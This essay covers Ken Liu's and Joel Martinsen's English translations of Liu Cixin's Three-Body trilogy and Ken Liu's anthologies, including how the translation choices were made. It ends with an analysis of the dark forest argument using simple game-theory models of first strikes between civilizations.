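# Ken Liu's translations of Chinese science fiction and the "dark forest" in technology debates

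## The books and who translated them

Ken Liu is an American novelist and translator who brought contemporary Chinese science fiction to many English-language readers. He edited and translated two anthologies of Chinese short stories, and translated the first and third novels of the Three-Body trilogy by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Joel Martinsen translated the second, which sets out the idea of the "dark forest", a universe in which civilizations hide, and destroy any others they find, because none can be sure of another's intentions. The phrase entered English through the trilogy, and writers on the internet, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence have since used it for their own purposes.

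Ken Liu came to translation after working in software and law, according to Alexandra Alter's New York Times article *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?* (2019). Born in Lanzhou, in north-west China, in 1976, he moved to California at eleven, studied English and computer science at Harvard and wrote software for Microsoft and a start-up. He then went to law school, practised corporate law and became a consultant in patent cases, a job he left in 2017 to write full time. His story "The Paper Menagerie" (2011) was the first work to win the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards, the genre's three main prizes. He started translating more or less as a favour. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese writer who had admired one of his stories online, asked his opinion of an English version Chen had commissioned, and Ken Liu redid it from scratch. Translation is now a sideline again, and his current biography lists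 his own novels first and mentions only occasional translations, the latest a version of the *Dao De Jing*.

### The story the novels tell

Liu Cixin, born in 1963, worked as an engineer at a power plant while he wrote the trilogy, whose formal title is *Remembrance of Earth's Past*. The story of *The Three-Body Problem* starts in the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of communism. Red Guards kill a physics professor in front of his daughter, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie. Years later, at a secret military base, she despairs of humanity and uses a transmitter to call in an alien civilization. The aliens, the Trisolarans, live on a planet with three suns whose motions they cannot predict, and they need a new home. Their invasion fleet will take more than four centuries to arrive. They send sophons ahead of it, proton-sized computers that spy on humanity and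 block its progress in physics by corrupting the results of particle accelerators.

In *The Dark Forest* the sophons can observe everything on Earth except thoughts. The United Nations therefore appoints four "Wallfacers", who must devise defences in their heads. One of them, the sociologist Luo Ji, works from a hint Ye Wenjie gave him and concludes that somebody will destroy any civilization whose location becomes known. He tests this by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and an unknown party destroys it. Luo Ji then threatens to broadcast the position of the Trisolarans' own planet. Because this would also expose Earth, he is threatening mutual destruction, and the fleet turns aside. The novels call this arrangement dark forest deterrence.

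*Death's End* follows the collapse of humanity's deterrent, a threat to broadcast the location of the Trisolarans' planet. Control of the broadcast passes to Cheng Xin, an engineer. The Trisolarans correctly judge that she is unwilling to use it, and they attack at once. The crew of a distant human ship sends the broadcast instead. Unknown aliens destroy the Trisolarans' planet and later the solar system, which they flatten into two dimensions.

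Two terms from outside the novels help explain why people who rarely discuss fiction took an interest in them. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that the galaxy seems able to hold many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. Luo Ji's answer is that they exist and are keeping quiet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and humanity faces several in the trilogy.

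### From a Beijing commission to the Hugo Award

The magazine *Science Fiction World* serialized the first novel from May to December 2006. SF Encyclopedia's *Liu Cixin* dates the book edition to 2007, but Publishers Weekly dates it to 2008. The sequels followed in 2008 and 2010, and by the end of June 2012 the trilogy had sold 400,000 copies in Chinese, according to China Daily's *Chinese sci-fi saga to have English edition in 2013* (2012).

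China Educational Publications Import and Export Corporation (CEPIEC), a state-owned company that usually imported and exported physical books, started the English edition without an American publisher. It held the English rights and hired the translators before it had found anyone to publish the books. In November 2012 it signed three translators, one for each volume. Ken Liu (2012), in *SANTI*, told readers of his website that he would translate the first book and called the schedule "aggressive". Martinsen had the second and Eric Abrahamsen, another translator from Chinese, the third. Abrahamsen, in *When a Body Meets a Body (and Another Body)*, described the signing ceremony that same day and explained that the three were already compiling a common vocabulary list. An early Chinese news report, which a reader pasted under his post, mixed up Abrahamsen's and Martinsen's assignments and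 listed Abrahamsen as the translator of *The Dark Forest*.

The plan then changed. China Daily (2014) still listed Abrahamsen among the translators in May. By November, when Ken Liu gave an interview for *Talking Translation* to Writing Chinese, a University of Leeds project, he had also become the translator of the final volume. He explained the change only by saying that things had played out that way, and added that the extra book had more or less put his own writing on pause.

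CEPIEC considered both Amazon and Tor Books, the American science fiction publisher, and chose Tor. The publisher's announcement, *Tor Books to Release The Three-Body Problem* (2013), billed the book as the first Chinese science fiction novel in English translation. Journalists repeated this description, but it is wrong. A contributor to a scholarly mailing list pointed out, in MCLC's *Chinese SF translations*, that Lao She's *Cat Country* and Chang Hsi-kuo's *The City Trilogy* had both come out in English long before. It is more defensible to call *The Three-Body Problem* the first major novel of China's recent new wave to appear in English.

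The dates of the Tor editions below come from GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* (2021), a listing by the Global Literature in Libraries Initiative.

| Novel | First published in Chinese | Tor edition in English | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Three-Body Problem* | 2006 (serial) | 11 November 2014 | Ken Liu |
| *The Dark Forest* | 2008 | 11 August 2015 | Joel Martinsen |
| *Death's End* | 2010 | 20 September 2016 | Ken Liu |

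In August 2015, the month *The Dark Forest* reached American shops, *The Three-Body Problem* became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award for best novel. Barack Obama praised the book, and Mark Zuckerberg recommended it on Facebook. Alter reported that the three volumes had sold nearly nine million copies worldwide by late 2019.

### Martinsen's share and Ken Liu's

Martinsen is a Beijing-based translator who used to be managing editor of Danwei.org, a website that translated Chinese media, according to Paper Republic's *Joel Martinsen*. Before the commission, he had translated an earlier Liu Cixin novel, *Ball Lightning*, for his own entertainment. He told Mei (2018), in *Q&A with translator of Liu Cixin's novel*, that he picked the second volume of the trilogy because he liked its sociological concepts and the way its crowds swing easily from one mood to another.

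Martinsen therefore translated the much-quoted passage that begins "The universe is a dark forest" and pictures every civilization as an armed hunter among the trees, as well as the whole conversation in which Luo Ji explains his reasoning. Specialists tend to credit the right translator. For example, *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a game-theory paper on the dark forest, credits Martinsen in its reference list. Neither translator contributed much to the metaphor itself, since the Chinese title, *Hei'an senlin*, means "dark forest".

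Ken Liu's connection to the dark forest idea is indirect but not trivial. He coined the word "sophon," which Martinsen also uses throughout his translation of the second book. Liu translated *Death's End*, in which deterrence fails and the reader sees a dark forest strike from the attacker's side. He also translated the first book, through which most readers came to the second.

Ken Liu also helped promote the novel. He thought CEPIEC had approached him partly because he belonged to the English-language science fiction community and could do this. In the interview with Writing Chinese, he described pitching Liu Cixin's essays to magazines and websites that science fiction readers follow, then translating them and getting them published. One of these translations, "The Worst of All Possible Universes and the Best of All Possible Earths", appeared on Tor's website in May 2014, six months before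 the novel. He also translated a short story that Liu Cixin had adapted from an episode in the book. He and his agent advised CEPIEC during its search for a publisher, and he introduced the novel to prominent writers in the field. He singled out David Brin as "instrumental" in promoting it. Brin, an American novelist trained in astrophysics, had published a survey of proposed answers to the Fermi paradox in 1983.

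It is hard to say how much this work contributed to the success. Liu Cixin told Publishers Weekly in 2015 that Ken Liu's skill deserved part of the credit for the American sales, and he praised Martinsen in the same answer, but Ken Liu had both conducted and translated that interview. Mingwei Song, a scholar of Chinese literature at Wellesley College, went further, telling Alter that few people outside China had noticed the rise of its science fiction until Ken Liu's translations suddenly made it visible. Song is not entirely impartial either, since one of the anthologies includes an essay of his. Still, the volume of Ken Liu's work supports Song's view. By 2019 Ken Liu had translated five novels and more than fifty shorter pieces, many by authors he had himself found on Chinese forums and messaging apps.

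### The two anthologies

Tor published *Invisible Planets* on 1 November 2016. It contains thirteen stories by seven authors and three essays, including the one by Liu Cixin from Tor's website. Quartz introduced it as help for readers who had finished *The Three-Body Problem* and did not know where to find more Chinese science fiction. *Broken Stars* contains sixteen stories by fourteen authors and three essays on how commercial success had changed the community of Chinese writers and fans. Ken Liu's list of his translations dates the first edition to 19 February 2019, while some catalogues give April 2020, the date of the paperback. Most of the stories in the two books had already appeared in English-language magazines, but Ken Liu noted in the introduction to *Broken Stars* that seven of its stories had not been translated before. He translated a few of the stories with other translators.

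Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" is the most widely known story in the first anthology. Hao took a degree in physics and then a doctorate in economics, and SF Encyclopedia's *Hao Jingfang* notes her recurring interest in what she calls "the history of inequality". She wrote the story in three days in December 2012, while she was a doctoral student. In it, the ground of Beijing turns over on a 48-hour cycle so that three populations can take turns on the surface while the others sleep. The five million people of First Space get 24 hours, the 25 million of Second Space get the next 16, and the 50 million of Third Space get the last eight, all at night.

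Lao Dao, who sorts rubbish in Third Space, smuggles a message into First Space to pay for his daughter's kindergarten. There he learns that machines could process the city's waste, but officials refuse to install them because tens of millions of people would lose their work. Lao Ge, a Third Space man who has made it into First Space, explains the economics. Unemployment had risen even as the economy grew, and printing money had not helped because the economy no longer followed the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The solution was to shorten the waking lives of the poor and give them manual work for the hours that remained. Hao reverses the usual worry about automation by showing a government that keeps the poor in their place by protecting their jobs from machines.

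Ken Liu's translation of Hao's "Folding Beijing" appeared in the magazine *Uncanny* in early 2015 and won the Hugo for best novelette the following year. Economists noticed it. Marginal Revolution's *Folding Beijing* (2016), a post on a widely read economics blog, called the story one of the best things its author had read all year and quoted the lines about the Phillips curve. But the post took the story as proof of China's growing creativity and did not discuss Hao's reasoning about unemployment. The World Economic Forum published an article by Hao on education, inequality and AI and cited the story as her credential. *Proletarian China*, a history of Chinese labour, discusses it at greater length, as a document of its time. The story still has little place in the argument over automation, which is a pity, since the mechanism Hao describes is specific enough to dispute.

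Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" first came out in Chinese in 2005 and concerns censorship online and off. Citizens of a state in 2046 may use only words from an official list of "healthy" ones, and the list keeps shrinking. Ma's argument is that people can always find a way round a list of banned words, so a censor determined to win has to forbid everything and then grant exceptions. Ma had set the story in an alternative New York to keep it at a distance from China, and for the English version he and Ken Liu moved it to an unnamed capital. In *China Dreams*, his introduction to the anthology, Liu nevertheless warned readers against treating the story as a straightforward attack on Chinese censorship.

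In Chen Qiufan's "The Fish of Lijiang", the story that Ken Liu translated as a favour, corporations alter their employees' sense of how fast time passes to get more work out of them. As in "Folding Beijing", the powerful take time from those who work for them.

Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", from *Broken Stars*, is the story most directly about machine minds. She alternates between a depressed woman living with companion robots and an invented episode in the life of Alan Turing, the English mathematician who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Her Turing builds a conversational program and confides in it. Xia moves from whether the program really understands him to what a lonely person needs from a listener and whether a machine can provide it. She published the story in Chinese in 2015, well before millions of people talked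 to chatbots about their troubles, and it seems less speculative now than it must have then.

These three stories have had little visible influence on English-language writing about technology or economics, and the anthologies as a whole have had less than the novels. Their clearest link to the AI debate is Chen Qiufan, who has work in both books. He later wrote the fiction for *AI 2041* (2021), a book with Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, about how artificial intelligence might change daily life. il manifesto global connected that partnership to the international attention that followed Liu Cixin's Hugo for *The Three-Body Problem*.

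## How Ken Liu translates, and what he says about it

Ken Liu told Alter that when he translates, he asks himself how to recreate "the overall effect". He does not try to reproduce a Chinese text sentence by sentence. His biggest change to the trilogy was to the order of its chapters.

### Putting the Cultural Revolution first

The English edition of *The Three-Body Problem* opens with the Cultural Revolution scenes, which appear as a flashback in the middle of the Chinese book edition. Ken Liu found the Chinese timeline chaotic because it kept jumping between a panic among present-day scientists and Beijing in 1967, and he decided that the story really began with the killing of Ye Wenjie's father. He proposed the move and expected Liu Cixin to refuse, but Liu Cixin agreed at once because he had wanted that order all along. His Chinese publisher had worried that such a political opening would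 never get past the censors and had put the scenes further in, where they would be less conspicuous, which Liu Cixin reluctantly accepted. He told Alter that the plot needs the Cultural Revolution because Ye Wenjie has to despair of humanity completely.

Joel Martinsen complicated this account in a comment under Language Hat's *Translating The Three-Body Problem*. He wrote that the 2006 magazine serial had run in the intended order, and that the Cultural Revolution material moved only when the novel came out as a book two years later. The English edition therefore restored an order that Chinese readers had already seen in print. The book publisher balked at something a magazine had already published, which fits how Ken Liu described censorship to Jing Tsu in *Paper Animals*. He said that officials issue vague guidelines and everyone below them plays it safe, so people avoid far more than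 is actually forbidden.

Liu Cixin now tells Chinese fans who can read English to choose Ken Liu's version of the first novel over his own. He thinks the book "gained something".

### Sophons, Trisolarans and a ruby maser

The Chinese word for the alien computers is *zhizi* (智子). It sounds the same as the word for "proton" (質子), but its first character means intelligence or wisdom, so a Chinese reader hears "proton" and sees something like "wise particle". No English word can do both. According to Loïc Aloisio, in *Translating Chinese Science Fiction*, "sophon" joins the Greek *sophia*, wisdom, to the ending of "proton" and "electron". The French translator, Gwennaël Gaffric, solved the same problem with "intellectron". Both words keep the two halves of the meaning and lose the pun. "Sophon" is the shorter and stranger of the two, and it looks like a word physicists might have come up with.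 (This explanation of the coinage is Aloisio's, not Ken Liu's.)

Ken Liu also invented the name "Trisolaris". In Chinese, the planet is called *santi*, "three bodies", and its inhabitants are *santiren*, "three-body people". *The 'Santi' Aren't Real*, a Sixth Tone essay by another translator of Chinese science fiction, compares his solution with that of the Netflix adaptation, in which a character announces that "the Santi are real". The essayist found that "Santi" sounded more foreign than "Trisolaran" and, without *ren*, did not mean a people.

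"Wallfacer", the English for *mianbizhe* ("one who faces the wall"), is harder to attribute to one translator. The Wallfacers first appear in Martinsen's volume, but he and Ken Liu worked from a shared set of terms. When an interviewer for Fantasy Literature (2016) suggested that the concept might puzzle Western readers, Ken Liu disagreed. He said that Buddhist and Daoist monks meditated in front of a blank wall, and that Christian anchorites had themselves shut up in tiny cells for much the same purpose.

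Ken Liu has said in one interview after another that the science is not the hardest part of such a book to translate, though people often assume it is. Modern Chinese took its scientific vocabulary from Western languages, at first by way of Japanese, so a translator is mostly turning the terms back into their Western originals. His favourite example is a "ruby-based traveling-wave maser" (a maser is the microwave counterpart of a laser), which he calls trivial to translate. The Sixth Tone essayist says the same about translating the science.

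The scientific explanations took more work than the terms. Ken Liu told Asymptote's *The Orbital Library* that he could not translate scientific passages word for word. He worked out the science and engineering himself, then described them in the way he thought would be clearest to English readers. For *Death's End* he read recent papers and discussed with Liu Cixin where the story needed updating. Several physicists checked his version of the first book, and he singled out John Chu for his help with the technical details. Chu later told the Tor/Forge Blog that he had compared both of Ken Liu's volumes with the Chinese and thought them superb. Chu is one of the few people to have made that comparison, but he is not a neutral judge because he helped Ken Liu.

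Jin Shengxi and Li Haoyu's statistical study of Ken Liu's style as a translator, *刘宇昆科幻小说译者风格研究* (2025), offers some outside support. They analysed his translations alongside the fiction he writes in English and found the translations dense with information and full of modifiers and explanatory clauses, as one would expect from a translator who often stops to clarify.

### Forms of address and habits of storytelling

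Ken Liu had much more trouble with *laoshi*. The dictionary translation is "teacher", but people also use the word to show respect to those who have never taught them anything, and characters in the trilogy call Ye Wenjie *laoshi* for different reasons. He told Noah Benjamin-Pollak in *Q&A* that Chinese speakers rarely address one another by name alone, and instead use titles, nicknames and honorifics that show their relative standing. Translators from Japanese can leave *-san* and *-sama* as they are because English readers have learned what these mean from decades of earlier translations. Readers have not yet learned Chinese honorifics this way. Ken Liu tried various solutions and in some places gave up to keep the story moving.

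Some of Liu Cixin's narrative habits are also less common in English-language science fiction. Ken Liu listed three for Writing Chinese: long extracts from invented documents, long technical lists, and changes of viewpoint in the middle of a scene. He and Liz Gorinsky, his editor at Tor, discussed at length which of these to rework and which to leave. In his postscript to *The Three-Body Problem*, he says he adjusted some techniques towards what American readers are used to and left others alone to keep the flavour of the original. He does not specify which he changed, so readers would have to compare the two texts to find out. He consulted Liu Cixin on every non-trivial change.

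*Death's End* posed a special problem because it contains three fairy tales that hide a coded message. Ken Liu normally leaves Chinese names untranslated, but in these tales he translated some and spelled others phonetically in English instead of in pinyin, the standard romanization, because he thought this would make the tales more enjoyable.

### Footnotes

American editors generally dislike footnotes in translated fiction, but Ken Liu told Benjamin-Pollak that he always pushes back. His notes explain things any Chinese reader knows, such as why it was politically dangerous during the Cultural Revolution to aim a powerful radio antenna at the sun, which propaganda had made a symbol of Mao. Readers who dislike the notes can skip them. Chinese readers of American novels have less need for notes because, he said, American culture is everywhere and they usually recognize the references. Even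 so, he told Structo (2019) that a Chinese translation of *Ready Player One*, an American novel full of pop culture references, would explain every one in a note, and that he had found such notes helpful as a child.

Ken Liu avoids replacing Chinese references with Western ones. He gave Quartz the example of *mao ruo Pan An*, which means that a man is as handsome as Pan An, a historical figure famous for his looks. Some translators would write "he was an Adonis", but Ken Liu thinks this is misleading because Adonis has Greek associations. He would explain Pan An in the text if possible, and otherwise in a note.

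In one note in *Death's End*, Ken Liu goes beyond explaining a reference and corrects a common belief about Chinese. After the narrator remarks that most of humanity's ideographic scripts have died out, Ken Liu writes that it is wrong to describe Chinese characters as ideograms, since the script is largely phonetic, and he recommends a book on the subject. A reader's comment under Language Log's *Ken Liu reinvents Chinese characters* (2016) quotes the note.

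A reviewer for Strange Horizons had the impression that Ken Liu's notes dealt more with Chinese history and culture, and Martinsen's with drier matters such as currency rates. Part of the difference must come from the books, as *The Dark Forest* is set much less in China. *A Comparative Study of Translator Styles in the English Translations* found significant differences between the English of *The Three-Body Problem* and that of *The Dark Forest*, but these must also come partly from the originals, which Liu Cixin wrote in different styles.

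### Changes to the portrayal of women

The English translation toned down the trilogy's sexism mainly in *The Dark Forest*, at Tor's request. Aiqing Wang (2021), in *Feminist Discussions on The Remembrance of Earth's Past Trilogy*, puts the number of edits at more than 1,000 and quotes Liu Cixin's account of them. Tor's editor, whom he called a feminist and extremely meticulous, wanted fewer words like "purity" and "angelic" for women, and objected to a description of the UN secretary-general as a beautiful woman. She also objected that all four Wallfacers were men. Liu Cixin resisted changing that, arguing that every American president had been a man too. He and Martinsen made the edits, which he found exhausting. He told Global Times, in *US publisher edits translated sci-fi novel for 'gender discrimination'*, that he understood the changes and put them down to cultural differences. A Chinese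 fan quoted in the same article thought editors should not impose their own interpretation.

Martinsen mentioned in his Language Hat comment that his volume also gained a new subplot, which replaced one that depended on an earlier novel then unavailable in English. Later Chinese editions adopted the new material.

Wang found smaller omissions in Ken Liu's two volumes, and it is unclear who asked for them. The English version of *The Three-Body Problem* omits "especially a girl" from a remark that Bach is the last music likely to captivate a child. It also drops a sentence saying that men and women think differently but the world needs both equally. Wang regrets this cut because the sentence reflects well on the author.

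The omission that matters most for the dark forest is in *Death's End*. Years after failing to send the broadcast, Cheng Xin reflects on her own weakness. In Chinese she concludes that she is nothing, "only a woman". In English the passage ends at "She was nothing." Ken Liu's version keeps an earlier line that describes her as "a woman, not a warrior", so nobody can have removed such remarks systematically. Still, the English makes the failure of deterrence seem a little more personal to Cheng Xin and less a result of her being a woman. Some Chinese readers have put great weight on her sex. Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, describes how people debating politics online in China use the trilogy to argue that feminine morality leads to destruction while masculine reason ensures survival.

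### Translation as performance

Ken Liu usually compares translation to performing music or theatre, a comparison he credits to William Weaver, who translated the Italian novelist Italo Calvino. A pianist playing from a score still has to choose a tempo and an instrument with an audience in mind. Translators make similar choices, but English-speaking readers see few translations and so have little sense of what a translator can and cannot do. The comparison also explains why he and Martinsen did not try to sound alike. Nobody would want two musicians to agree on one way to play a composer, he told Tobias Carroll in *Ken Liu Will Keep an Open Mind*.

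Ken Liu does not think translators are free to do whatever they like. In the Structo interview, he said a translator has duties to the author, the text, the new readers, the Chinese readers who know the original and the editor, among others, and he admitted that these duties conflict. His cautionary example is the American modernist poet Ezra Pound, whose versions of classical Chinese poems he regards as colonial appropriation because Pound remade them to suit his own idea of Chineseness. In the postscript to *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu writes that the best translations into English do not read as though they had been written in English, and that they let the reader glimpse another culture's way of thinking.

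His practice is in some tension with this ideal. He moved chapters and rewrote explanations, and Jin and Li attribute his style partly to his following the norms of English. His refusal to adapt the text applies mostly to cultural knowledge. He will not replace Pan An with Adonis, for example, though he will rewrite an account of particle physics for an American reader.

His insistence on this is partly political. When Asymptote asked why Chinese fans cared so much about the novel's reception abroad, he blamed "the colonial legacy of the modern world". He said Americans and Britons are used to exporting their culture and do not know what it is like to have a beloved book validated by a more powerful culture. He hoped that Chinese fans would one day not care what Westerners thought. He would like no language to carry more prestige than another, but considers this about as likely as the wildest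 ideas in science fiction. The trilogy's success also did not persuade him that much of the world's science fiction would ever reach English.

### Are the stories about China?

Ken Liu's warning about "The City of Silence" is part of his broader objection to reading Chinese science fiction as a report on China. He told Tsu that he did not think "Chineseness" a meaningful category for analysing fiction, and that people who want to learn about China should read a good non-fiction book. Nobody, after all, reads Scandinavian crime novels to learn about Scandinavia. He told Carroll that Americans distrust China and picture it as a dystopia, so they find dystopias in its fiction that confirm their prejudices. He still held this view in 2024, when he said in Illinois Public Media's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters* that he was not even convinced there was such a thing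 as Chinese science fiction.

Yet Liu himself has supplied much of the evidence for reading the stories politically. He told Eric Abrahamsen, in *Ken Liu on science fiction*, that many people read Han Song's surreal fiction as thinly veiled criticism of the Chinese state, and that Chen Qiufan's novel *Waste Tide* is about the exploitation of migrant workers. He added that a story that looks escapist to a Westerner "may contain sharp barbs" that a Chinese reader can decode, some of them aimed at the West. He told Tsu that writers under censorship become masters of historical allusion and metaphor, and that their readers learn to follow them. *Broken Stars* includes a novella by Baoshu in which Chinese history runs backwards, from the Beijing Olympics through the Tiananmen protests to the Cultural Revolution and beyond. As of 2019, no publisher in China had printed the novella. Fear of the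 censors also determined the order of chapters in the Chinese edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, the novel that made the genre famous.

He also has good reason to be guarded, so his public comments on politics probably leave out some of what he thinks. He told Alter that he worries about the authors' safety and tries not to say things that could get them into trouble. In 2019 China refused him a long-term visa without explanation, and he would not speculate about why.

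Ken Liu's considered position is more moderate than the slogans. He told Fantasy Literature that every book has a political and social background, and that Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke are full of theirs. In his view, the mistake is to notice politics only in foreign books, or to notice nothing else in them. That seems right, though politics matters more to some stories than to others, a distinction he tends not to draw in public. A reader who misses the politics of Baoshu's novella or "The City of Silence" has missed most of the story. The case for reading the trilogy politically is weaker, since Liu Cixin has repeatedly asked people to read it as world science fiction. Anyone who treats the dark forest as a guide to Chinese strategy needs better evidence than the author's nationality.

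### Optimism, and what he leaves alone

Asymptote's interviewer found *The Three-Body Problem* very pessimistic about humanity's long-term survival and about how much science could help. Ken Liu replied that Liu Cixin was an optimist and that the next two books would make this clearer. He quoted Liu Cixin as saying that science and technology can bring a bright future, though reaching it will require terrible sacrifices.

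Two years later, after the publication of *Death's End*, in which the solar system is flattened, he was still defending this view. He told Carroll that these were "incredibly happy stories". He argued that everything dies eventually, including the universe, so a story is not a tragedy merely because it ends in death, and what matters is how people get there. He thought the books showed the universe as uncaring but beautiful, rather than dangerous, and humanity as a tiny species that manages to rise above itself. This is a defensible description of the trilogy's mood, but it is harder to reconcile with the plot, in which unknown aliens destroy whole worlds on purpose.

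Ken Liu does not discuss the dark forest argument itself in any of these interviews. He comes closest to its use in technology debates when replying to a Fantasy Literature interviewer, who had heard from Chinese fans that the series was really about China's cut-throat internet companies. Ken Liu said that Liu Cixin had been surprised by that reading too, but that people who spend every hour competing in such an industry will naturally see it everywhere. He says more about artificial intelligence, which he compares with the camera, a copying machine that eventually made cinema possible. He discusses it as a means of making new art and does not mention machine translation.

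## The dark forest argument and whether it holds

Ken Liu does not address the dark forest argument itself, which takes up only a few pages of *The Dark Forest*. At the start of the novel, Ye Wenjie suggests that Luo Ji study "cosmic sociology", or how civilizations around different stars would treat one another. She gives him two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing and expanding while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She also mentions two concepts he will need, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, and leaves him to work out the rest.

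### From two axioms to a first strike

A civilization that discovers another cannot tell whether its neighbour is peaceful. Even if it could, it would not know whether the neighbour considered it peaceful, or what the neighbour believed about its beliefs, and so on without end. People on Earth can usually break this "chain of suspicion" by talking. Between stars, a question and its answer may take centuries, and a hostile civilization would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one.

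A civilization also cannot safely ignore a primitive neighbour. Humans went from the first steam engines to nuclear weapons in less than 250 years, so in a similar "technological explosion", a harmless civilization might overtake its discoverer before the next message arrived. Under the axioms, civilizations have a motive for conflict, because each puts survival first and all eventually compete for the same matter as they expand. Luo Ji concludes that a civilization should destroy any other it finds, and that it should hide because the others will reason the same way.

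*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a physics paper, describes a different way for threats to appear suddenly. Time passes slowly for a civilization travelling close to the speed of light, so from its point of view rivals elsewhere would develop very fast. The paper treats this as a strong motive for such a civilization to hide, or to destroy potential rivals.

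The advice to hide is older than the novel. In Murray Leinster's story "First Contact" (1945), a human ship and an alien ship meet in space, and neither crew dares go home in case the other follows. David Brin's 1983 survey of answers to the Fermi paradox included the possibility that self-reproducing probes roam the galaxy and destroy any civilization that reveals itself. A character in Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) compares humanity to an infant crying in a forest full of wolves. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), an essay written in 2005, proposed that evolution might favour inconspicuous civilizations whether or not they chose to hide.

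The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, pointed out that Liu Cixin made killing the rational policy for every civilization. Brin and his contemporaries had thought only that civilizations might hide for fear of one or a few killers. Liu Cixin's claim is much stronger, and most of the criticism concerns it.

### Dark forest deterrence

Luo Ji's threat to broadcast the Trisolarans' location resembles nuclear deterrence. But he needs only a transmitter, because other civilizations would carry out the attack, and nobody could call it off once he had sent the message.

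It also has the main weakness of nuclear deterrence. Once the enemy has attacked, carrying out the threat saves nobody, so the threat works only while the enemy believes the person at the switch would carry it out anyway. The Trisolarans believe this of Luo Ji but not of Cheng Xin, so deterrence collapses in *Death's End* when she takes over.

The truce before that fits awkwardly with the chain of suspicion. Two civilizations with every reason to destroy each other live in peace for decades because each has a fair idea of what the other will do. Sophons can explain this within the novels, since they carry messages instantly, removing the delay the chain depends on. But this means Luo Ji's argument does not fully apply to the trilogy's best-developed relationship between two civilizations.

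### When a strike pays

Whether it pays to strike depends on quantities that the novels leave vague. The small model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A civilization has found another and must either destroy it or leave it alone. Let *p* be the chance that the other will destroy it, *L* the loss if that happens, *c* the cost of a strike, *q* the chance that striking exposes it to a fatal reply, and *G* the gain from peaceful contact. Striking pays when

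*pL* > *c* + *qL* + (1 − *p*)*G*

The left side is the expected loss from leaving the other civilization alone. The right side adds up the resources the strike uses, the risk of retaliation and the value of the lost contact, which counts only if the other civilization was not going to attack. In each case below, *p* is 0.01, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 1.

| Case | Left side | Right side | Does striking pay? |
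|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a reply, no gain from contact (*q* = 0, *G* = 0) | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| A 2% risk of a fatal reply (*q* = 0.02, *G* = 0) | 10 | 21 | No |
| Some gain from contact (*q* = 0, *G* = 10) | 10 | 10.9 | No |

In the first case, which is Luo Ji's, extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it outweighs the downside of a strike, and a larger *L* strengthens the argument. In the second case, *L* appears on both sides. As *L* grows, the other terms stop mattering and the decision depends on whether *p* is greater than *q*. That is, it depends on whether the neighbour the civilization has found is more dangerous than the ones it has not found, which fear of extinction cannot settle.

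In the novels, strikes take little effort and are hard to trace. The alien who destroys the solar system in *Death's End* is a minor functionary doing routine work. But the more the universe resembles a dark forest, the more armed civilizations may be watching when one attacks. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) applied Cold War lessons to this problem and concluded that even irrationally aggressive civilizations could probably be deterred, because an attacker has to consider witnesses it has not detected. The same unseen civilizations that carry out Luo Ji's threat would then also be a reason not to attack.

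Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* works out how much these unseen parties matter. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assume a fixed set of players, and Dam drops that assumption. In one example, a civilization knows that its neighbour will keep attacking, about as strong a case for striking as there could be. If it looks two steps ahead, it can rely on striking being the better choice only if it puts the chance of an unseen party intervening at about 45% or less. Over six steps the limit falls to 40%, and over two hundred to 4%. Above the limit, there is always some possible belief about the unseen parties that makes striking the worse choice, since they might punish an attacker or help a civilization that held back. Advice to hold back runs into the same difficulty, and Dam recommends neither course.

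### What the axioms leave out

Changkun Ou tried to derive the whole argument formally in *Dark Forest Theory*, a blog post from April 2026, and revised it in September with computer-checked proofs. The conclusion does not follow from the two axioms alone. Civilizations that put survival first and share finite resources could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced treaties between them, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they could communicate quickly and often.

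Ou therefore adds five conditions:

- No authority stands above the civilizations.
- They cannot verify one another's intentions.
- Messages take a very long time.
- Technology can leap ahead suddenly.
- Striking first can improve a civilization's chance of survival.

The second and fourth are the novel's chain of suspicion and technological explosion. The mathematics does not use the axiom about finite matter. Competition for resources may make civilizations more hostile, but the derivation depends only on fear.

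Even if all five conditions hold, the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. The case for hiding requires only that some hostile civilizations exist and that broadcasting makes a civilization easier to find. If extinction is bad enough, a slightly higher risk of discovery outweighs anything a civilization might gain from contact.

Whether a civilization should strike depends on how often strikes succeed. In Ou's model, a failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back. A civilization should therefore strike only if it thinks the other side is more likely to attack than its own strike is to fail. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, that threshold is roughly 30%. Treating extinction as even worse does not lower it.

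The threshold can also stop the chain of suspicion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other civilization will attack regardless. A peaceful civilization might add the chance that the other will attack out of fear, which raises the danger to 19%, then 27%, and eventually to certainty. Ou made this argument in the original post and withdrew it in the September revision. It works only if some peaceful civilizations would strike at almost any level of fear. If none of them would strike until the danger passes 30%, a 10% danger doesn't lead any of them to attack, and the fear stops growing.

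That does not make peace certain. A civilization that expects the other to fire still does best to fire first, so mutual attack is as stable as mutual restraint. With these numbers, attack is also the safer choice for a civilization that doesn't know whether the other will fire.

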